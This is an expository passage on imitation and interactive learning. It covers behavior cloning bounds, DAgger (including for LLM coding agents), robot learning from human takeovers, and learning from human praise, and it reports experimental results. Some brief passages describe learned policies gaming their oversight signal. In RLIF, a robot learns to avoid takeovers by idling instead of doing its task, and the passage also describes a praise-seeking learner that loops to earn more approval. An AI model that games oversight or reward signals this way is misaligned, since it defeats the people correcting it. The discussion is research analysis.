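Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the $T^2$ bound, a common argument for interactive methods, overstates the case for them. They prove that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty when four conditions hold. The expert must always take the same action in the same state. The set of policies the learner can choose from must include the expert's own. The policy must share its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural policies do, instead of learning a separate rule for each. Finally, training must minimize the logarithmic loss, the sum of $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$ over the expert's actions, which heavily penalizes giving a recorded action a very low probability.

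Suppose the learner sees $n$ expert runs, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The task length $T$ does not appear in the formula for the shortfall. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

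The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until their first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's recordings therefore contain evidence about how often the learner will leave the path. Only runs with a disagreement can lose reward, and each loses at most $R$. The older argument added up the error rates of $T$ separate steps, which can greatly overestimate the chance of leaving the path if the errors cluster in a few runs. The two results are compatible. A policy with a given $\varepsilon$ can still lose $T^2\varepsilon$, but the number of demonstrations a learner needs may grow more slowly than that formula suggests.

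Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this rate for every problem, even if a mistake takes only one step to repair. In their experiments, a simulated walker and an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider copied expert networks in tasks of 50 to 500 steps, and the length made little difference to the regret. Regret did rise with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which had to become more complex as the strings grew longer.

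Those learners had the same network architecture as their experts, so a perfect copy was always possible. A household robot that learns from its owner lacks this advantage. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* lists obstacles such as networks with too little capacity, noisy sensors that hide part of the state, and human demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot. If no available policy matches the expert exactly, the drop in performance from the mismatch can again grow with the length of the task, depending on the loss and on how one measures the mismatch. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$, and in the worst case interaction does not help with that either.

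Foster and colleagues also identify cases where interaction can still help. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, labels on the learner's own states improve the guarantee by replacing $R$ with the reward lost to a repairable mistake. They also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very intricate pattern, but any error is easy to correct at the second step. A cloned policy has to learn that pattern, while a policy trained with DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a few episodes. In a similar task, the agent learns far more from an expert who reports how much worse each alternative action would be than from one who only names the best. An agent could also seek out a state that reveals what kind of expert it is copying, which DAgger doesn't do because it labels whatever states the agent happens to reach. Foster and colleagues admit that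 some of these examples are contrived, and they expect the practical benefits of interaction to depend on the problem.

### Continuous movement and the price of a label

Robots bring a further difficulty because their actions are usually continuous, and a policy will hardly ever turn a joint by exactly the same angle as an expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the favourable results for discrete actions, such as button presses, don't carry over. Even when disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, there are problems where the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with the length of the task. In their simulation of one such system, doing nothing eventually led to less error than any learned policy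 did, because the learned policies' small corrections amplified one another.

Other methods besides interaction can also limit the growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error grew much less if the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking, or used a diffusion model, which can represent several different responses to one state. Plain cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same result, that a better learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the system itself is unstable, such as a pole balanced on end, no method can in general prevent this growth using recordings alone. These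 are worst cases, though, and the walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments showed no such growth even though it also had continuous actions.

Whether interaction is worthwhile also depends on the unit of feedback being counted. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, but an owner could label one tilted mug without commenting on the rest of the episode. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labelled states. Their version of DAgger picks one random state from the learner's latest run, requests a label for it and updates the policy immediately. Suppose each such label costs $C$ times as much as one step of a demonstration. For the same budget, their guarantee is better than the one for cloning when $C$ is well below $R/u$. With $R = 100$ and $u = 1$, a label may cost many times as much as a demonstrated step and still be worthwhile.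 If mistakes cannot be repaired, $u$ is as large as $R$ and the advantage disappears.

Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps each, with trained networks as experts. On several of them, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. A hybrid that starts with demonstrations and then collects labels outperformed both pure methods in some settings for the same annotation effort. The hybrid suits human experts, who can often demonstrate a task fluently but find it tedious to annotate someone else's attempt. In the original DAgger, the expert labels every state. Later variants reduce the work by letting the person choose when to take over, or the robot choose when to request help.

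### DAgger for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can drift as a robot can. If it edits the wrong file early on, everything it reads afterwards reflects that error. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to agents that repair software over many turns of searching, editing and testing. The state is the whole history of the attempt so far. At each turn, either the student (the agent being trained) or a stronger teacher model acts, and the teacher's share of the turns falls as training proceeds. The teacher also supplies the action it would take at every turn, including those where the student acts, and the student trains on the teacher's actions.

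The students were two small models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialized in programming. All the methods below except GRPO, which used a smaller set of 293 tasks, drew their training tasks from the same collection, SWE-Gym. Li, Qiang and colleagues tested them on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with automatic tests:

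| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO, reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning of the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the best of the other methods, by 3.9 and 3.6 points. Distillation also trains on the student's own states, but the student always acts alone while the teacher scores its choices word by word. A weak student goes wrong early, so much of the teacher's feedback concerns attempts that have already failed. The comparison with cloning therefore better shows the value of correcting the student on its own states. DAgger beat cloning by 4.4 and 6.4 points.

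More direct evidence comes from measuring how far the 4B student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this if cloning keeps refining the student's behaviour in situations the teacher reaches but doesn't correct it in those the student reaches by itself.

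The size of the gain is less certain. A lead of 3.9 points is 18 more solved tasks out of 466, and each score has a standard error of about two points. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, DAgger beat on-policy distillation by one task with the smaller student and by three with the larger. In February 2026, OpenAI also stopped using the benchmark to measure frontier models, after an audit found that such models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. These flaws matter less when students start from the same model and differ only in their training, but faulty tests still add noise.

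The teacher was also a model, not a person. It labelled every turn of every attempt on a pool of 2,338 training tasks, without the fatigue or inconsistency that can affect human labellers. The results support labelling a learner's own states, but they are not evidence that people could provide as many labels of that quality.

### When the environment changes afterwards

Even with perfect labels, DAgger's guarantee covers only the kinds of states that the agent reaches during training. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee also applies only to average performance over all the rounds. A self-driving car could satisfy it by following lanes very well but avoiding collisions badly, even though it must do both on the road. The average may also include states that early, clumsy policies reached but the final policy never visits, and the sequence of policies might not settle on a good one.

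The guarantee does not cover a changed environment, because the error rate $\varepsilon$ and the repair cost $u$ both describe the environment in which the expert gave the labels. If the household robot has trained with DAgger on cupboards that pull open, it has labels for a missed handle or a slipped grip. At a cupboard with a push latch, it may treat the closed door as the result of its own slip and adjust its grip to pull again.

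The owner can run DAgger again in the new home, but the robot must first fail at the cupboard while someone who knows how the latch works is watching.

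## What does a robot learn when a person takes over?

An owner who sees the robot tugging at its new cupboard can take the controls, push the latch and return control to the robot, rather than only labelling the mistakes afterwards. This ends the failure immediately and produces a recording of how to recover from it. What the robot learns from that recording depends heavily on the training method.

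### Why taking over is easier than labelling

In DAgger, the expert has to name the right action in every state the learner reached. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent their robot arm ten movement commands a second and allowed up to 200 steps for the longer tasks. Labelling a full 20-second attempt would mean specifying 200 small movements, and people don't think about movement in this way. When they steer an arm, they can see it drift and correct it immediately. They can't do this when labelling a recording, because they never see what a label would have done.

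HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide when to help. The person watches the robot act, takes control when it is doing badly, steers it back to a good position and lets go. The robot then trains on the person's actions and the original demonstrations, using ordinary supervised learning. According to *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), methods of this type discard the stretches in which the robot acted, or treat them as unlabelled. The person therefore supplies no labels while the robot is doing well.

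Takeovers are convenient, but their recordings cover fewer of the robot's own mistakes than DAgger's labels do. A recording starts in a state the robot reached by itself, then follows the person's path. If the person misses a mistake, the robot gets no correction for it.

### What a takeover can tell the learner

Suppose the robot grips a mug too high, the mug tilts, and the owner takes over for two seconds to straighten it. The recording contains her movements, but it also shows what the robot was doing just before she stepped in, what happened afterwards, and every stretch in which she saw no need to act. The main methods use different parts of it:

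| Method | What it uses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's actions, as examples to copy | The person acts well |
| Sirius | All recorded actions, weighted by how far the person seems to have trusted them | The person steps in soon after a mistake begins |
| RLIF | The start of a takeover, as a penalty | The person steps in when the robot is doing badly |
| MILE | Both the takeovers and the times when none occurred | The person's decisions follow a pattern that a model can learn |
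| HIL-SERL | All actions and their results, as experience for estimating values | The task has a reliable measure of success |

Sirius still learns by imitation. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) explains that Sirius marks a fixed stretch of the robot's actions before each takeover as poor and gives them zero weight in training. So the robot that tilted the mug copies the owner's recovery but not its own bad grip. But if the owner reacts late, the mistake may come before the marked stretch, and the robot will then copy it.

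RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a person starts to take over, and the robot learns from that reward by reinforcement learning. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, note that this relaxes the assumption that the person's corrections are nearly optimal. Someone with clumsy hands can still see that the robot is about to drop a mug. But a robot may also avoid takeovers without doing the task, for example by waiting beside a cabinet instead of opening it. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, ran RLIF in its original form on a simulated cabinet door, its performance rose for about 3,000 training steps and then fell rapidly. They attribute this to the policy having learned mainly to avoid takeovers, so they added a reward for success before comparing RLIF with other methods.

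MILE also learns from the times when nobody takes over, because it models when people do and do not step in. If the robot carries ten mugs and the owner interrupts only once, the other nine trips are mild evidence that she approved, provided she was watching.

### HIL-SERL's training loop

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with a reward for success. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns each task on the real robot as follows:

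1. The researcher chooses the cameras, usually on the robot's wrist, and crops and shrinks the images to 128 by 128 pixels.
2. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. It is usually more than 95% accurate, and the researcher can add examples of the cases it gets wrong.
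3. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration buffer, a store of past experience.
4. The robot starts practising from varied positions, and a second buffer stores what happens. The person watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions.
5. The steps under human control go into both buffers. The robot's own steps go only into the second.
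6. Meanwhile, a separate process draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version to the robot.
7. The person steps in often at first and then less and less, until the policy succeeds by itself.

The even split in step 6 keeps corrections from being drawn too rarely when the robot's own attempts outnumber them. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 steps and the other buffer holds 20,000, the learner will draw each correction, which is stored in both, nine times as often as each step of the robot's own.

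The learner estimates a function $Q(s, a)$, the return it expects if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its current policy afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action the policy would take there. Only the last step of a successful attempt earns a reward, but repeated updates pass its value back to the steps that led to it. The policy then shifts towards actions with high $Q$. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a reward of 1, success 40 steps away is worth about 0.30 and success 20 steps away about 0.54, so the robot has a reason to be quick. If the owner took a detour when she straightened the mug, HG-DAgger would copy the detour, while HIL-SERL could drop it after finding a shorter way.

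If the owner always finishes the job herself, the robot overvalues states in which it was about to fail, because they appear to lead to success. Luo, Xu and colleagues therefore warn against long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

### The 2024 experiments

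For most tasks, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger with the same number of demonstrations and practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of takeovers. They then tested each policy 100 times without help. These are some of the results:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into a holder | 95% | 100% | 1.25 hours |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 41% | 100% | 2 hours |
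| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 26% | 100% | 2.5 hours |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 2% | 100% | 6 hours |

HIL-SERL scored 100% on all the tasks. HG-DAgger's reported average was 49.7%, but that includes two fast tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where the comparison policy was trained by plain behavior cloning, without takeovers. On the other ten tasks with 100 trials each, HG-DAgger averaged 54.2%. HIL-SERL was also quicker, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6.

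Both methods had the same amount of human control, but HIL-SERL also had the success classifier and learned from everything the robot did between takeovers. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of combining takeovers with a reward and practice over copying the takeovers alone. Takeovers also mattered within HIL-SERL. When Luo, Xu and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on the dashboard, though it stayed at 100% on object flipping. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

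Luo, Xu and colleagues also disturbed the trained robots during the tasks. They moved the motherboard while the robot was inserting a memory card, pulled the timing belt out of shape and forced grippers open to make them drop objects. The robots followed the moving slot and picked up the dropped objects again. They credit the regrasping to practice, during which the robot had learned to connect a poor grasp with later failure. The robot could track the motherboard because the system measures positions relative to where the gripper starts, and each episode started from a different place, so training had in effect already moved the target. These tests were filmed demonstrations without success rates, so they show that recovery was possible but not how reliable it was.

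### What happened when other groups ran HIL-SERL

Iavorskaia and colleagues asked whether a robot that has already learned a task roughly should have to relearn it. Their method, Res-HIL, first clones 20 demonstrations and freezes the resulting policy. A second network then learns a correction, or residual, that the robot adds to each movement:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}}$$

The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with its cloned behaviour. When a person takes over, the training target for the correction is $a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}$. If the frozen policy would have moved the gripper 5 mm to the left and the person moves it 2 mm to the right, the target is 7 mm to the right. Res-HIL also penalizes the three steps before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty on the last step. These penalties apply to only the first two takeovers in an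 episode, and success earns 10, so avoiding takeovers can never be worth more than finishing the task.

The tests covered inserting a peg, fitting a vent lid and routing a cable around an obstacle into a socket. The cable task counts twice, once with two cameras and once with a third that let the robot see the obstacle. Online training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others. The table gives success over 50 starting positions, averaged over three training runs for the online methods:

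| Task | Clone of 20 demonstrations | Clone of 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 64% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 50% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

HIL-SERL failed completely at the cable task in both versions. But its training runs in 2024 had lasted at least an hour, so it might have learned the task with more time. On the vent lid task, it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first. Counting those attempts as successes would raise its score to 100%. A robot that learns from values may find a fast method that the person never intended, which is less likely with a policy tied to demonstrations.

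How Res-HIL used the takeovers mattered more than having them. A version with a residual policy and takeovers, but without the three additions described above, reached 24% on the easy peg and 0% on the cable. In separate tests on the easy peg, the full method converged to 100% in eight minutes. Without the penalty before takeovers, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without direct training on the human corrections, it reached 20%.

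It is less clear whether Res-HIL saved people any time. Recording 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour. Res-HIL needed 20 demonstrations, which would take 12 minutes at that rate, and 45 minutes of supervised training, for a total of 57 minutes. The person controlled the robot for only part of the training but had to watch all of it. For about the same amount of a person's time, Res-HIL's success rate with two cameras was 88% instead of 80%.

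*ReF-HIL* reversed the ranking from 2024. On all five of its tasks, HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 95% |

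The new method, ReF-HIL, is designed to speed up the early stage of value learning. It learns a separate estimate of value from successful human experience and penalizes the main learner for valuing a human-like action below this estimate. It also ranks the robot's actions just before a takeover below the human-like action, and assigns a failing value to states the person marks as beyond rescue. Five minutes into training on the cable task, this guidance cut the average error in estimated values along one successful run from 0.648 to 0.136. Without it, success on the task dropped from 95% to 46.7%.

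A second component, the "action fence", marks out a range of actions close to what people did in similar states. Inside the fence, the robot may choose whatever has the highest value, with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, the method pulls the robot back. After about 70 minutes, success on the cables was 90%, but only 45% when an imitation penalty was added inside the fence, though each figure comes from a single training run. The fence did not help on the gear task, where success rose from 95% to 100% without it.

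In a fourth set of experiments, by Lin and colleagues, HIL-SERL scored between 75% and 90% on five more tasks. Its results across the four sets range from 0% to 100%, but the tasks, training times, robots and operators also differed. In each study, the researchers' own method had the best average. Researchers know how to tune their own system, so even without bad faith, the size of any lead is hard to trust. Comparisons within one system are more dependable, such as the tests in which Res-HIL lost most of its performance when it stopped training directly on corrections.

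### Giving corrections more weight

*DexHiL* (2026) applied takeovers to a robot with a multi-fingered hand. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. An operator wearing a motion-capture glove could take over the arm and hand together. The model then trained by imitation in rounds, each with ten new recordings per task.

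Corrections are rare, so they have little influence on training unless the method gives them extra weight. If a category of data makes up a share $P(c)$ of the recordings and the researcher wants it to have a share $P^*(c)$, each sample gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

DexHiL sets the target share of corrections at one half. If they make up 10% of the data, each correction counts five times and every other sample about 0.56 times. The method also throws away everything before the last takeover in an attempt, because the actions there are often inconsistent or wrong. The table shows successes in 20 trials after each round:

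| Task and training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a tissue: weighted corrections | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Pull out a tissue: unweighted corrections | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Pull out a tissue: more demonstrations | 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Lift a soft toy: weighted corrections | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Lift a soft toy: unweighted corrections | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lift a soft toy: more demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

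Unweighted corrections helped no more than ordinary demonstrations, and for the soft toy they ended up helping less. Weighting the corrections made them more effective than extra demonstrations, but with 20 trials per score, the final leads are only about two standard errors.

Han and colleagues report that their method needed 13 minutes of human work instead of 20. The 13 minutes match 60 demonstrations of ten seconds each plus 60 corrections of three seconds each, and the 20 minutes match 120 ten-second demonstrations. Neither figure includes time spent watching the robot.

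### Learning while the robot works

DexHiL collects a batch of data, trains on it, and then puts the new policy on the robot. RECAP (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also works in batches. According to Gu and colleagues, it trains the whole model on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, and conditions the model on each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do. Because both methods train in separate offline phases, a robot may repeat a mistake until the next update.

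TIDE, the system in *Training in Deployment*, updates the policy during the same session. It records only who performed each action and doesn't need to estimate how good the action was. The policy plans 50 movements at a time, and TIDE labels each block of 50 "human" or "policy" according to who performed it, leaving mixed blocks out of training. The policy learns to produce both kinds of behaviour, depending on the label it receives as input, and it always receives "human" when the robot works alone. It can therefore learn about the task from the robot's own actions without trying to reproduce them when the robot works alone.

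TIDE has no reward model, but at the end of each episode the operator confirms whether the task succeeded, and the system discards failed episodes. After every five successful episodes, the system makes a new version of the policy available, and the robot switches to it between episodes.

In a session to teach the robot to insert a screwdriver bit, the 41 successful episodes contained 21.6 minutes of movement, and people controlled only 3.69% of it, or about 48 seconds. TIDE draws five-sixths of its training samples from the new data and splits these equally between human and policy blocks, so those 48 seconds supplied about 42% of all training samples. Each block lasts 1.7 seconds, so a shorter takeover produces no human block, even if it helped at the time.

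Gu and colleagues tested TIDE on four tasks for a two-armed robot, with 20 unaided trials per method and task. Each training session took less than an hour, using eight high-end graphics processors. They measured full completion as well as progress, the share of a task's intermediate steps that the robot finished. TIDE made more progress on every task than the starting policy or a policy trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations. The closest comparison was with a "fixed policy" version, which collected takeovers for the same length of time but trained only afterwards:

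| Task | TIDE's progress compared with the fixed policy | Difference in full completions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a screwdriver bit | Equal | 0 |
| Fold a towel | Higher | +1 |
| Hang a towel | Equal | +1 |
| Pack a chain into a box | Higher | +2 |

Four extra completions in 80 trials could easily be chance, and Gu and colleagues themselves call the final performance comparable. The benefit of updating during deployment is that the robot improves sooner. They also tested the labels separately, on the screwdriver bit:

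| Training data | Progress |
|---|---|
| Human and policy blocks, with labels | 80.0% |
| Human and policy blocks, without labels | 65.0% |
| Human blocks only | 67.5% |

With the labels, the robot completed six more of the 40 steps in 20 two-step trials. Takeovers also became less frequent during the session, but Gu and colleagues caution that this alone does not isolate the effect of learning. They did not repeat the training sessions to see how much results vary, or test whether the robot retained what it learned long term. Because the system keeps only successes, it learns least about the situations in which even the operator's help failed.

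### When people step in at inconsistent moments

Several of these methods treat the start of a takeover as evidence that the preceding action was bad. Zhang and colleagues tested how consistently people time takeovers. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over ten frames (a third of a second), and for one, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds).

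Late or inconsistent takeovers confuse a learner that penalizes the last action before a takeover. If the owner reacts late, the learner penalizes a harmless movement made after the mistake. If she lets a risky grip pass on Monday but interrupts it on Tuesday, the same action has two different results, and an ordinary $Q$ function stores only their average.

GAINS instead learns a distribution of returns for each action, in the form of 25 quantiles in each of two networks. Suppose one way of lifting a mug brings a return of 10 half of the time and −1 the other half, when the owner interrupts. A slower way always brings 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so an ordinary learner prefers the risky lift. GAINS samples several candidate actions and picks the one with the best results in the lower part of its distribution:

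$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \sum_{\tau_j \le \tau_{\text{th}}} z_{\tau_j}(s_t, a_i)$$

Here $z_{\tau_j}$ is the return at quantile $\tau_j$, and $\tau_{\text{th}}$ sets how much of the distribution counts. With $\tau_{\text{th}} = 0.5$, the lower half of the risky lift's returns averages −1, so GAINS chooses the slower lift. It also discards the highest estimates during training to keep values from becoming too high. Too much caution slows learning. A simulated robot learned to pick up a cube noticeably more slowly with $\tau_{\text{th}} = 0.1$ than with 0.7.

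GAINS reached 94% success on a long simulated task of arranging boxes. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that mostly imitated the corrections did as well as GAINS. On real robots, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug.

In the simulations, people decided when to step in, but a trained program supplied the corrections. For the box task and a rope task, where GAINS had its clearest leads, that program had learned through GAINS. All the methods received the program's corrections, but their style may have suited GAINS best. The experiments show that GAINS works well with human timing, but because they did not vary how consistent the operators were, they do not show how much of its lead comes from coping with inconsistency.

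### Letting a program take over

A program can also take over. In UniIntervene++, a learned scheduler repeatedly chooses among three controllers. One is the policy in training, another steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the third, CodePolicy, follows a plan for the task based on where the cameras locate the objects. The scheduler receives a small penalty for using either of the last two, and at regular intervals it must let the policy act alone to show what it can do without help. A person remains available for emergencies.

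Lin and colleagues report that their method succeeded 89.67% of the time on average across five tasks, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL. The robot still needed about as much help, but programs provided nearly all of it. People and programs together controlled 56.04% of the steps. On a task of moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as it improved.

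Much of the human knowledge was now in the plan. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy from two tasks, final success was zero on both. A plan for pulling cupboard doors open would not help with a push latch, so this kind of automation works best where someone already understands the task.

### Same task or new situation?

All of these experiments trained and tested a robot on the same task. They differ in how far the tests departed from ordinary practice:

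| Study | What varied in the tests | Lasting change in objects, layout or dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Starting positions; in filmed demonstrations, moved targets and forced drops | None |
| Res-HIL | Starting positions and the way the robot held the part | None |
| ReF-HIL | Starting positions | None |
| DexHiL | Repeated trials with a tissue pack and a soft toy | None |
| TIDE | A fixed set of starting states | None |
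| GAINS | Random noise, lost contact, and briefly doubled or inverted commands | None |
| UniIntervene++ | Repeated trials on the training tasks | None |

GAINS came closest to testing changed dynamics. In the rope task, Zhang and colleagues doubled the robot's movements and, in half of the episodes, swapped up and down. The disturbance lasted only two steps in an episode of up to 70, so the robot had to recover from an unexpected position but never had to learn the new dynamics. Across the four simulated tasks, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average, which Zhang and colleagues report as 43% better than HIL-SERL.

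The evidence therefore supports takeovers as a remedy for self-induced shift and brief outside disturbances. There is little evidence on novelty, because none of these studies trained a robot, permanently changed its environment and then measured the drop and recovery in performance. The training times of under an hour suggest that a robot could relearn a task quickly after a change, but they come from settings where the demonstrations, success measure and starting policy all fitted the task.

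After a real change, those aids could hinder learning. HIL-SERL's reward comes from a classifier trained on images of the old scene, so it may misclassify success at a new cupboard. Res-HIL penalizes large corrections, which makes sense when the cloned policy is nearly right. But at a push latch, the frozen policy still pulls, so the correction must both cancel the pull and add a push, which makes it larger than either movement. ReF-HIL's fence would at first surround the pulling motions that people had demonstrated earlier, and would move only as new takeovers accumulated.

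A changed goal adds another difficulty, because the robot can't tell from the takeover alone why the person intervened. If the owner grabs the arm as the robot lifts a mug towards the cupboard, she may be correcting a clumsy grip, or she may want the mug on the open shelf.

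## Can ratings and comparisons keep a learned reward accurate as behaviour changes?

If the owner praises the robot whenever it puts a mug on the open shelf, the robot gets evidence about her goal that a takeover may not provide. With enough of these judgements, it can learn to predict her opinion of behaviour she hasn't seen and use the prediction as its reward. But she has only judged things the robot has already done, and it starts to do other things as it learns.

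### Learning to predict approval

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, removes the environment's reward altogether. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch an agent and press one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns a function $\hat H(s, a)$ that predicts the signal for each action, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

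$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s, a)$$

After each signal $h$, the program calculates the error $h - \hat H(s, a)$ and moves its prediction a small step towards $h$. If the person presses nothing, the program leaves the prediction unchanged, because they may have stopped watching.

TAMER assumes that a person who approves of an action has already considered its consequences, so it does not add up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It still has to account for the time people take to react. In Mountain Car, a game where the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread each feedback signal over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

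Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by signalling approval of their play. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. A program that learned from the game's own reward needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

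Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as an agent improves, which would make $H$ change over time. They chose a learning method that could follow such changes but did not test the idea.

### Why praise fades

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two runs the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the same safe but slow detour. The table shows the ratings for the first step of that run:

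| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad before and to criticize it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback depends on the learner's current policy. They proposed to treat it as an estimate of the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour:

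$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the $Q$ values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Suppose that leaving a mug on the table is worth 2 to the owner, moving it to the counter 6, and putting it on the shelf 10. The advantage of the counter changes as the robot learns:

| Stage | Table | Counter | Shelf | $V$ | Advantage of the counter |
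|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2.4 | +3.6 |
| Middle | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5.8 | +0.2 |
| Late | 0% | 5% | 95% | 9.8 | −3.8 |

At first the owner is delighted to see a mug on the counter. Later she hardly comments, and once the robot has learned about the shelf, she objects to seeing a mug on the counter.

A learner that treats praise as a fixed reward can unlearn good behaviour when its owner comes to expect that behaviour and praises it less. If its prediction for the counter falls from 3.6 towards 0.2, any other action with a stored value between the two will eventually rank higher, and the robot will abandon the counter. In TAMER, faint praise is more harmful than silence because silence causes no update. An ordinary learner that counts silence as zero reward lowers its prediction after silence too. A learner that adds up praise may also find a loop that keeps producing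 it, such as taking a mug off the shelf to put it back.

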